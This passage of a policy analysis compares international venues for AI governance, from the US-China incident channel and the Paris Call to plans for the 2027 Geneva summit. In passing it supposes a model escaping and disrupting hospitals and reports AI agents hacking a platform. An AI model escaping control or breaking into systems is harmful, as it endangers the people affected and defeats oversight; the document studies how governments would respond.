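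Each government also has reasons to keep quiet, because an honest alert reveals what a model can do and how badly its developer controlled it. The receiving government must decide whether to believe the alert, since a spy agency could describe a deliberate attack as an accident. Repeated alerts about minor incidents would help, because officials on both sides would learn what a truthful message looks like before they had to rely on one.

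The AI channel also works only if both sides answer it. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from the American defence secretary. The same could happen with the AI channel if trade relations worsen, because the talks behind it grew out of trade negotiations. The trade truce between the two countries runs only until 10 January 2027, and Washington tightened its chip controls three days before the Shenzhen meeting.

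A more hopeful sign is that the two governments also agreed in September to sign a memorandum on crisis communication between their armed forces. Wang Zichen, of a Beijing think tank, told the Associated Press that the emphasis on contacts between working officials suggested an attempt to make relations less dependent on the two leaders, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). Any such attempt will succeed only if the officials keep meeting when their presidents are quarrelling.

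### The Paris Call

President Macron presented the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November 2026. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) reported that six countries signed, including France and Canada, along with ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. They promised to have models tested externally "where appropriate" and to share alerts about serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

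The promise on alerts adds to the Seoul commitments, which were about each company's own framework and barely mentioned incidents. It also involves companies directly. A developer usually learns of an incident before its government does, so an alert from the company could arrive sooner than one that passes through two foreign ministries. However, the promise on testing has the same escape clause as much of the Bletchley Declaration. It also has no deadline, so outsiders will find it hard to tell when a signatory has broken it.

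Macron had some success with a similar pledge on cybersecurity in 2018. About 50 countries supported it at first, without the United States, which joined three years later. A pledge that starts small can therefore still succeed, but six countries is far fewer than 50. If Google and Meta stay out, two of the largest developers will not have promised to pass on alerts.

### The G7 process and China's proposed organisation

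The G7 began its Hiroshima AI Process in May 2023, under Japan's presidency. That October it published a voluntary code of conduct with 11 actions for developers of advanced AI, from testing models to sharing information about incidents. Since February 2025 the OECD has run a questionnaire in which companies explain how they follow the code. About 20 organisations, including Google and OpenAI, answered in the first round. The OECD publishes the answers but does not grade them. Readers can compare companies on the same questions, which the Seoul frameworks did not allow, but a company can still describe its practices too favourably.

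China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed a World AI Cooperation Organisation in July 2025 and suggested Shanghai as its headquarters. The organisation would coordinate national policies and technical standards and help developing countries build and use AI. Many governments would find practical help from China more attractive than another G7 declaration. The plan has far less detail on who would test Chinese models or report their failures.

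The proposal fits poorly with China's other statements. In September 2026 its Foreign Ministry said that the UN should have the central role in AI governance and that China was also ready for dialogue with the United States (Xinhua, 2026). When a reporter asked in November about a US agreement with nine countries on AI supply chains, the ministry objected to "closed" and exclusive groupings (China News Service, 2026). China would answer that its organisation is open to all and would support the UN. Even so, a Shanghai-based organisation would give China much more influence than it has at the UN in New York.

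### Who is present and what each venue can do

None of the venues in this section does all five jobs of a forum: building a shared understanding, setting standards, collecting promises from companies, checking on members and handling incidents.

| Venue | Who takes part | Jobs it is suited to | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN panel and dialogue | All UN members, though the United States objects to the panel | Shared understanding; discussion of standards | Access to models, checks, a way to handle incidents |
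| US-China dialogue and channel | Two governments | Incidents; comparison of testing methods | Companies, other countries, public rules |
| Paris Call | Six countries and ten companies | Company promises; incident alerts | United States, China, Google, Meta, deadlines |
| G7 Hiroshima process | Seven countries, the EU and volunteer companies | Standards; company promises and reports on them | China, verification of the reports |
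| China's proposed organisation | Open to any country | Standards; help for developing countries | A stated role in testing or incidents |

The largest gap in these venues is verification. Several can collect promises or compare practice, but none sends anyone to check whether a government or company did what it said. The OECD's questionnaire comes closest, but it relies on companies to report on themselves. Neither the AI summits nor the G20 fills this gap.

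Coverage of incidents is also thin. If a Chinese developer's model escaped and disrupted hospitals in Kenya, China might use its new channel to warn the United States in case the model spread. But the US-China arrangement doesn't require either country to tell Kenya, and the Paris Call places no duty on China. Guterres's proposal for sharing near misses would cover Kenya, but it has not been adopted.

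### Do many venues weaken the rules?

SCSP worried about forum shopping when it designed FAIRR, and governments have since done it. The United States rejects a UN process in which other countries can outvote it, but accepts a channel with China and G20 texts that it can block. China advocates for the UN, proposes its own organisation and negotiates privately with Washington. Companies can also choose among forums. Google and Meta, for example, signed the Seoul commitments in 2024 but not the Paris Call.

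A choice of venues also lets a government look active without accepting much. It can cite its signature on one text when asked why it refused another. Having many venues also puts small countries at a disadvantage. In 2026 governments had AI meetings to attend or follow in New Delhi, Geneva, Chapel Hill, Bridgetown and Miami, not counting the Paris Call. A ministry with two officials who understand the subject cannot prepare properly for all of them, whereas the United States and China can send a team to each.

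But there is little sign that governments would accept stricter rules if they had fewer forums to choose from, as the argument assumes. Without the US-China channel, the Trump administration would almost certainly not take its AI incidents to the UN, and the two countries would have no agreed way to warn each other. None of these venues has yet imposed a demanding rule that others could undercut. Governments are choosing among soft commitments, and having a choice has so far done little to weaken them.

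The case for having several forums is strongest where they serve different purposes. Two rivals can discuss an escaped model more frankly in private than in front of 191 other governments. The UN can give Barbados and Kenya a say in rules that would affect them, which neither the G7 nor a bilateral deal can do. Companies can sign the Paris Call but have no vote at the General Assembly. Kerry and colleagues had such differences in mind when they argued for a distributed network.

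Duplication is also less harmful for some tasks than for others. A government that receives the same incident alert through two channels loses only a few minutes. Two scientific reports can correct each other, and Bengio's part in both should limit pointless contradictions. Two standards do more harm, because a developer can follow the easier one and still claim to meet an international norm. If the UN adopted common baselines for frontier AI, a government that disliked them could cite the Carolina Principles, which discourage new regulation, and a company could cite its answers to the OECD.

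Forum shopping is therefore a modest problem now, but it would become a serious one as soon as a venue asked for something difficult, such as the independent oversight that Guterres wants. Until then, the scattered arrangements for reporting incidents need more urgent attention. The US-China channel, the Paris Call and the laws in California and New York each have different criteria for what to report, or no published criteria, so a single escaped model could count as a serious incident under one of them and fall outside the others.

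## How to design a lasting forum: members, hosts, staff and follow-up

A forum that meets more than once has to decide who belongs, who hosts, who does the work between meetings, who sets the agenda and who checks that promises are kept. The AI summits have no formal rules on any of this. Velasco and colleagues proposed some in a memo for governments, written before the Paris summit and posted online in January 2026.

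The memo's 30 authors include Belfield, Bengio, Snidal and several researchers at Chinese institutions. Another, Henry de Zoete, led Britain's work on the Bletchley summit and helped negotiate the Seoul one. The memo's verdict that both summits succeeded is therefore partly organisers' judgement of their own work.

| Choice | AI summits so far | G20 | Financial Stability Board (FSB) | Plan by Velasco and colleagues |
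|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who belongs | Whoever the host invites | 21 members, though the United States left one out in 2026 | A fixed list of national authorities and international bodies | 16 core members, plus guests |
| Who hosts | A volunteer with the current host's support | Members in turn, by regional group | No yearly host; permanent base in Basel | Core members bid, region by region |
| Who staffs it | The host's officials | The host's officials | A permanent secretariat | A small lasting team and the host's officials |
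| Who sets the agenda | The host | The host | Members, by consensus | Core members for frontier AI, the host for the rest |
| Who checks promises | Outside groups | Mostly outside groups | Members, through monitoring and peer review | No clear answer |

### Who belongs

The host of an AI summit has always chosen the guests. Governments could instead agree on criteria for a fixed membership, combine permanent members with invited guests, or open the summit to every country. A small group can reach agreement more easily, but the countries left out may see it as a club for rich countries.

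Velasco and colleagues propose dividing the summit into two tracks. Leading AI countries would use the core track to negotiate about frontier AI, and a larger group of countries would use the wider track to discuss how AI can serve the public. The memo recommends concentrating political declarations on the core track, so most countries would attend without negotiating the main text. The main AI developers would probably attend the core track as observers, whereas SCSP would have given companies votes in FAIRR.

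The memo gives four possible criteria for core members: AI capabilities, legal authority over leading developers, concentration of expert talent, and existing or planned regulation. It then suggests 16 members, 12 of which also belong to the G20.

| List | Members |
|---|---|
| Both | Australia, Canada, China, the EU, France, Germany, India, Italy, Japan, South Korea, the United Kingdom, the United States |
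| G20 only | The African Union, Argentina, Brazil, Indonesia, Mexico, Russia, Saudi Arabia, South Africa, Türkiye |
| Core list only | The Netherlands, Singapore, Spain, the United Arab Emirates (UAE) |

The core list consists of the governments that backed the testing statement on the second day at Bletchley, plus China, India, the Netherlands, Spain and the UAE. Adding China would be the biggest change, because Britain kept it out of the talks on testing in 2023.

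The core list matches the frontier AI industry better than the G20 does. The 20 companies that signed the Seoul commitments come from six countries, all on the core list. The G20 lacks one of these, the UAE, which is home to two of the companies. The core list also includes the Netherlands, home to ASML, whose machines chipmakers need to print the most advanced chips, and Singapore, which has led joint tests by the network of AI safety institutes. Spain's place is harder to explain, since it has no leading developer and the EU already has a seat. The EU and five of its member countries would hold six of the 16 seats.

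But the core list has no member from Africa or Latin America. It covers just under half the world's population, compared with about 80% for the G20. Kenya would be a good addition because it helped to found the network of institutes and would give the core an African member.

Russia has no leading frontier developer, and without it the core members could speak more freely about weaknesses in their computer systems. But they could not question Russia about hackers or influence campaigns. The core group is therefore better suited to testing frontier models, while the G20, which includes Russia, is better suited to dealing with misuse and interference.

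Neither list makes consensus easy. Reducing the membership from 21 to 16 removes some possible objections, but both lists include the United States and China, whose disagreements are the hardest to resolve.

### Who hosts

Velasco and colleagues describe four ways to choose a host. Countries can take turns in a fixed order, as in the G7, or bid to host, as they do for the yearly UN climate conferences. Hosting can also rotate between regions, or two countries can host together, as Britain and South Korea did for the Seoul summit. The memo combines bidding with regional rotation. Core members in the chosen region would bid, and the core group would choose the host two years in advance.

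Under this proposal, only core members could host, so a region without one would never get a turn. The memo also says that neutral venues are best for attracting the major AI powers, yet its core list leaves out Switzerland, the host of the next summit. Switzerland has two leading technical universities and has trained its own large language model, so it seems to meet the criteria at least as well as Spain.

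The real selection of hosts was much less formal. UVEK and EDA's *Austragung eines KI-Gipfels in der Schweiz* (2026), draft papers from the Swiss ministries responsible for communications and foreign affairs, explains that the hosts form a loose troika like the G20's. There is no written procedure, but the current host has considerable influence over who hosts next. Switzerland had expressed interest in hosting at Bletchley and again in Paris, and its officials had been in close contact with the Indian organisers since December 2024.

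Other countries also wanted the 2027 summit. Swiss officials helped chair India's working groups, planned a joint event at the World Economic Forum and budgeted 130,000 Swiss francs for the bid, including 50,000 for an exhibition stand in New Delhi. When the Swiss government confirmed its plans on 28 January 2026, India had not yet announced its decision. According to the Federal Council's *AI Summit 2027* (2026), the final decision would be made at the New Delhi summit three weeks later. Switzerland's president, Guy Parmelin, announced there that Geneva would host in 2027 and the UAE in 2028, according to Digital Watch's *Geneva to host 2027 global AI summit* (2026).

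The informal method found two willing hosts in a row, an achievement for a series without rules. But a candidate host has to please one government rather than a group of members, and has little reason to criticise that government's agenda while waiting for an answer. Switzerland also got 16 months' notice rather than two years.

### How often to meet

The summits have become less frequent. Less than seven months passed between Bletchley and Seoul, but 16 months will pass between New Delhi and Geneva. The Geneva date is partly due to cost, since the Swiss ministries wanted to hold the summit next to the UN's AI for Good event so that the two could share visitors and costs.

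Velasco and colleagues recommend a yearly summit, with an interim meeting between summits where experts and ministers from the core countries would review the science and the progress on earlier promises. An interim meeting six months after the New Delhi summit would have taken place in August 2026, a few weeks after OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face. Governments could have compared what they knew and asked OpenAI what it had changed, rather than waiting for the next summit, which will come 11 months after the incident.

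*Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026), a page from the Swiss communications office BAKOM, describes a different kind of preparation, a series of consultations and other events called "Road to Geneva" that are open to governments, companies, researchers and civil society. These should bring in more opinions than a closed meeting would, but a government is unlikely to explain in public why it missed a target or to discuss a test result that could help an attacker.

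### Who does the work and chooses the subjects

A summit can rely entirely on the host's officials, keep a small team from one host to the next, or create an independent secretariat. Velasco and colleagues favour the small team, with more staff added only if the work grows. An independent secretariat would provide the most continuity, but governments would have to negotiate its budget and location. For example, China might not trust a secretariat at the OECD because China is not a member.

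Most international organisations were set up before they began to hold summits. The AI series began with the summits, which saved time and money in 2023 but postponed negotiations over staff and rules. By the time those negotiations take place, each government will have seen how useful it is to host a summit without staff or rules.

The memo's process for setting the agenda is based on the European Union's, in which three successive presidencies prepare a joint 18-month programme. Three summit hosts would work together in the same way, and a committee of core members would decide what to discuss about frontier AI. The host would choose the subjects for the wider track.

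The memo also leaves each host with final authority over what its summit produces. A host could therefore accept the joint programme, hold the required session on frontier AI and publish nothing about the session. Unlike the current series, the plan would guarantee that governments discuss frontier AI, but it would not guarantee that they agree on anything.

Velasco and colleagues warned that a broad agenda could draw the summits into arguments about matters such as social media rules. This happened in Paris, where JD Vance attacked the EU's law on online platforms. Their main reason for a core track was that no other forum was dedicated to the most capable systems. That reason is weaker now because the Paris Call and the US-China dialogue both took up frontier AI outside the summit series in 2026.

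By February 2026 the hosts had adopted part of the memo's plan without any formal decision. It was known that India, Switzerland and the UAE would host in turn, Swiss officials had worked on the Indian summit, and Parmelin said he looked forward to working with the UAE. But the three countries had not published a joint programme. The Swiss ministries preferred to choose their themes after New Delhi, because AI was changing so quickly that an earlier choice might soon be out of date. That is a good reason to leave new topics open, but it does not apply to promises that companies made in 2024.

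### Switzerland's plans for June 2027

The Geneva AI Summit will take place on 21 and 22 June 2027 at Palexpo, an exhibition centre. Its motto is "Bridging Innovation and Trust". The Federal Council (2026), Switzerland's government, set two priorities in August: AI as a driver of prosperity and progress for all, and "trustworthy, responsible and safe use of AI". It appointed Fabiola Gianotti, who ran CERN from 2016 to 2025, to coordinate the preparations and recruit important participants.

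Like earlier hosts, Switzerland has its own reasons for holding a summit. The UVEK and EDA papers mention showing off Swiss research and encouraging small firms to use AI. They also describe efforts at UN headquarters to move digital policy from Geneva to New York. A successful summit might help Switzerland resist these efforts.

The Swiss government expects the main event to cost about 6 million francs. By the ministries' figures, Britain spent roughly 43 million francs on Bletchley, and France spent €13 million on Paris, excluding security. Switzerland would save money by using Geneva's existing conference facilities and by inviting ministers instead of heads of government, whose protection would add several million francs. Albert Rösti, the minister in charge, was convinced in September that the summit would succeed despite its fairly small budget, according to Netzwoche's *Bundesrat Albert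 Rösti und Digitalswitzerland machen die Schweiz fit für den KI-Gipfel* (2026).

A draft budget from December 2025 set aside 375,000 francs for lunches and coffee breaks for about 2,200 people, and 85,000 for five working groups that would prepare the content. The second figure somewhat understates the resources for content, because the ministries provide their officials' time separately. The draft included no money for work after the summit, although the government says it wants lasting results.

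Sponsors are to pay part of the summit's costs. Under the draft terms, a company that gave at least 250,000 francs would get a place on a panel in the official programme and two seats at a dinner for important guests. The Federal Council has since said that contributions will not influence the summit's direction, official agenda or political outcomes. Even without control over the agenda, a sponsor on a panel gets a hearing that a poorer organisation may not get.

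### Will Geneva return to severe risks?

The mention of "safe use" returns safety to a host's stated priorities, after a New Delhi declaration that did not contain the word. But neither the government's announcement nor BAKOM's page refers to frontier AI, loss of control or the Seoul commitments. La Télé's *Sommet mondial de l'IA à Genève* (2026) reported that when Rösti spoke for about 40 countries at the UN dialogue in July, the threats he named were arbitrary surveillance, disinformation and the weakening of institutions. He also wanted developing countries to take part in AI and said its governance had to work in practice.

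Linda de Ventura, a Swiss Social Democrat, and 14 other members of parliament proposed that the government use Geneva to start work on a binding international agreement on severe risks from highly capable AI. The government opposed their motion in November, though it partly shared the concern, according to Inside IT's *Bundesrat lehnt ersten Vorstoss zum KI-Gipfel ab* (2026).

Members of all the parliamentary groups have also called for the summit to centre on global AI risks (Schurter 2026, *Bundesrat Rösti will schwache KI-Regulierung*). The Green politician Gerhard Andrey, who supports a cross-party motion, wants independent tests of AI models and an international basis for handling extreme risks, as exists for nuclear energy and large banks (Andrey 2026, *Parldigi direkt*). He suggests that Switzerland's national test institute for cybersecurity could do for AI what the country's Spiez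 laboratory does for chemical and biological hazards.

Andrey writes that the government hesitated at first but now supports the cross-party motion. If he is right, ministers are more willing to raise severe risks than their published priorities suggest, even though they do not want to commit to a treaty process. A testing institute would also be easier to deliver, because Switzerland could set one up alone. Its results would matter abroad only if developers let it test their models.

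France and India used the host's freedom to set the agenda to move the summits away from severe risks. Switzerland could use it to return to those risks without asking the other participants to change any rules, but the UAE could then drop the subject again in 2028.

### Who checks the promises

The weakest part of the plan by Velasco and colleagues is checking whether companies and governments keep their commitments, which they do not treat as a separate choice. They suggest that a secretariat could track commitments and that interim meetings could review progress, but they do not say who would publish the results or what would happen to those that had done nothing.

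Even a very small staff could have helped at the Paris summit by giving every delegation, on the first morning, a list of the 16 original signatories of the Seoul commitments, with a link to each company's safety framework or a note that none existed. The list could also have recorded that governments had promised to work on common risk thresholds but had not agreed on any. Outside groups such as METR collected much of this information, but ministers had no obligation to look at it.

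The staff would need the right to publish the list without the host's permission. France, for example, would have had to name Mistral, a French company, while trying to attract investment in its AI industry. Switzerland could face a similar conflict if it accepts money from a company that has not published the framework it promised. IBM, for instance, has a document that METR does not count as a framework, and it was among the firms that told the Swiss ministries they might take part in or support the summit. Nothing in the papers shows that IBM became a sponsor.

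A list is much less demanding than the FSB's peer review. It would show whether a company had published a framework, but not whether the framework was any good. Governments could assess the frameworks' quality later, perhaps with help from the AI safety institutes. Governments would also have to make promises that someone can check, since the New Delhi declaration contains hardly any.

### Leaders or continuity

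Hosts work hard on a summit they can shape. Sunak and Macron staked their reputations on theirs, and Velasco and colleagues think this kind of attention helps negotiators obtain commitments. If the agenda and guest list were fixed, future hosts would have less to gain, and other leaders might send junior ministers instead. The memo therefore treats lasting political support as more important than any particular set of rules.

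That freedom also lets each host ignore what the last one started. Permanent rules and staff reduce this problem, as they have at the FSB. But most officials who work on AI lack the legal powers that the FSB's members already have. They may need a head of government to grant them these powers, so a forum on AI would suffer more than the FSB if leaders stayed away.

But attention does not guarantee results. Seoul was the least glamorous of the four summits, and its leaders met only by video, yet it produced the only company promise with a clear deadline. Paris attracted far more leaders but set no deadline. The companies that made their promises in Seoul knew they would face a much larger audience in Paris, which may have helped make the deadline effective. This is a good argument for the memo's combination of yearly summits and interim meetings, because officials could negotiate promises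 at a quiet meeting and make them due at a prominent one.

It also suggests that a forum needs only a few fixed rules. Each host could still choose the theme, the guests and most of the programme, but would have to keep the small staff, name the date of the next meeting and hold a session on earlier promises. A leader would give up perhaps half a day of a two-day summit. A host could cancel the session, but everyone would notice.

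Switzerland and the UAE could start without waiting for 16 countries to agree. Each could lend two or three officials to a joint team, with a public staff list and budget, that stays in place until the end of the 2028 summit. The team would have no power over any company or government, and the 2029 host could dissolve it, but until then it would be responsible for taking the promises made in Geneva to the next meeting.
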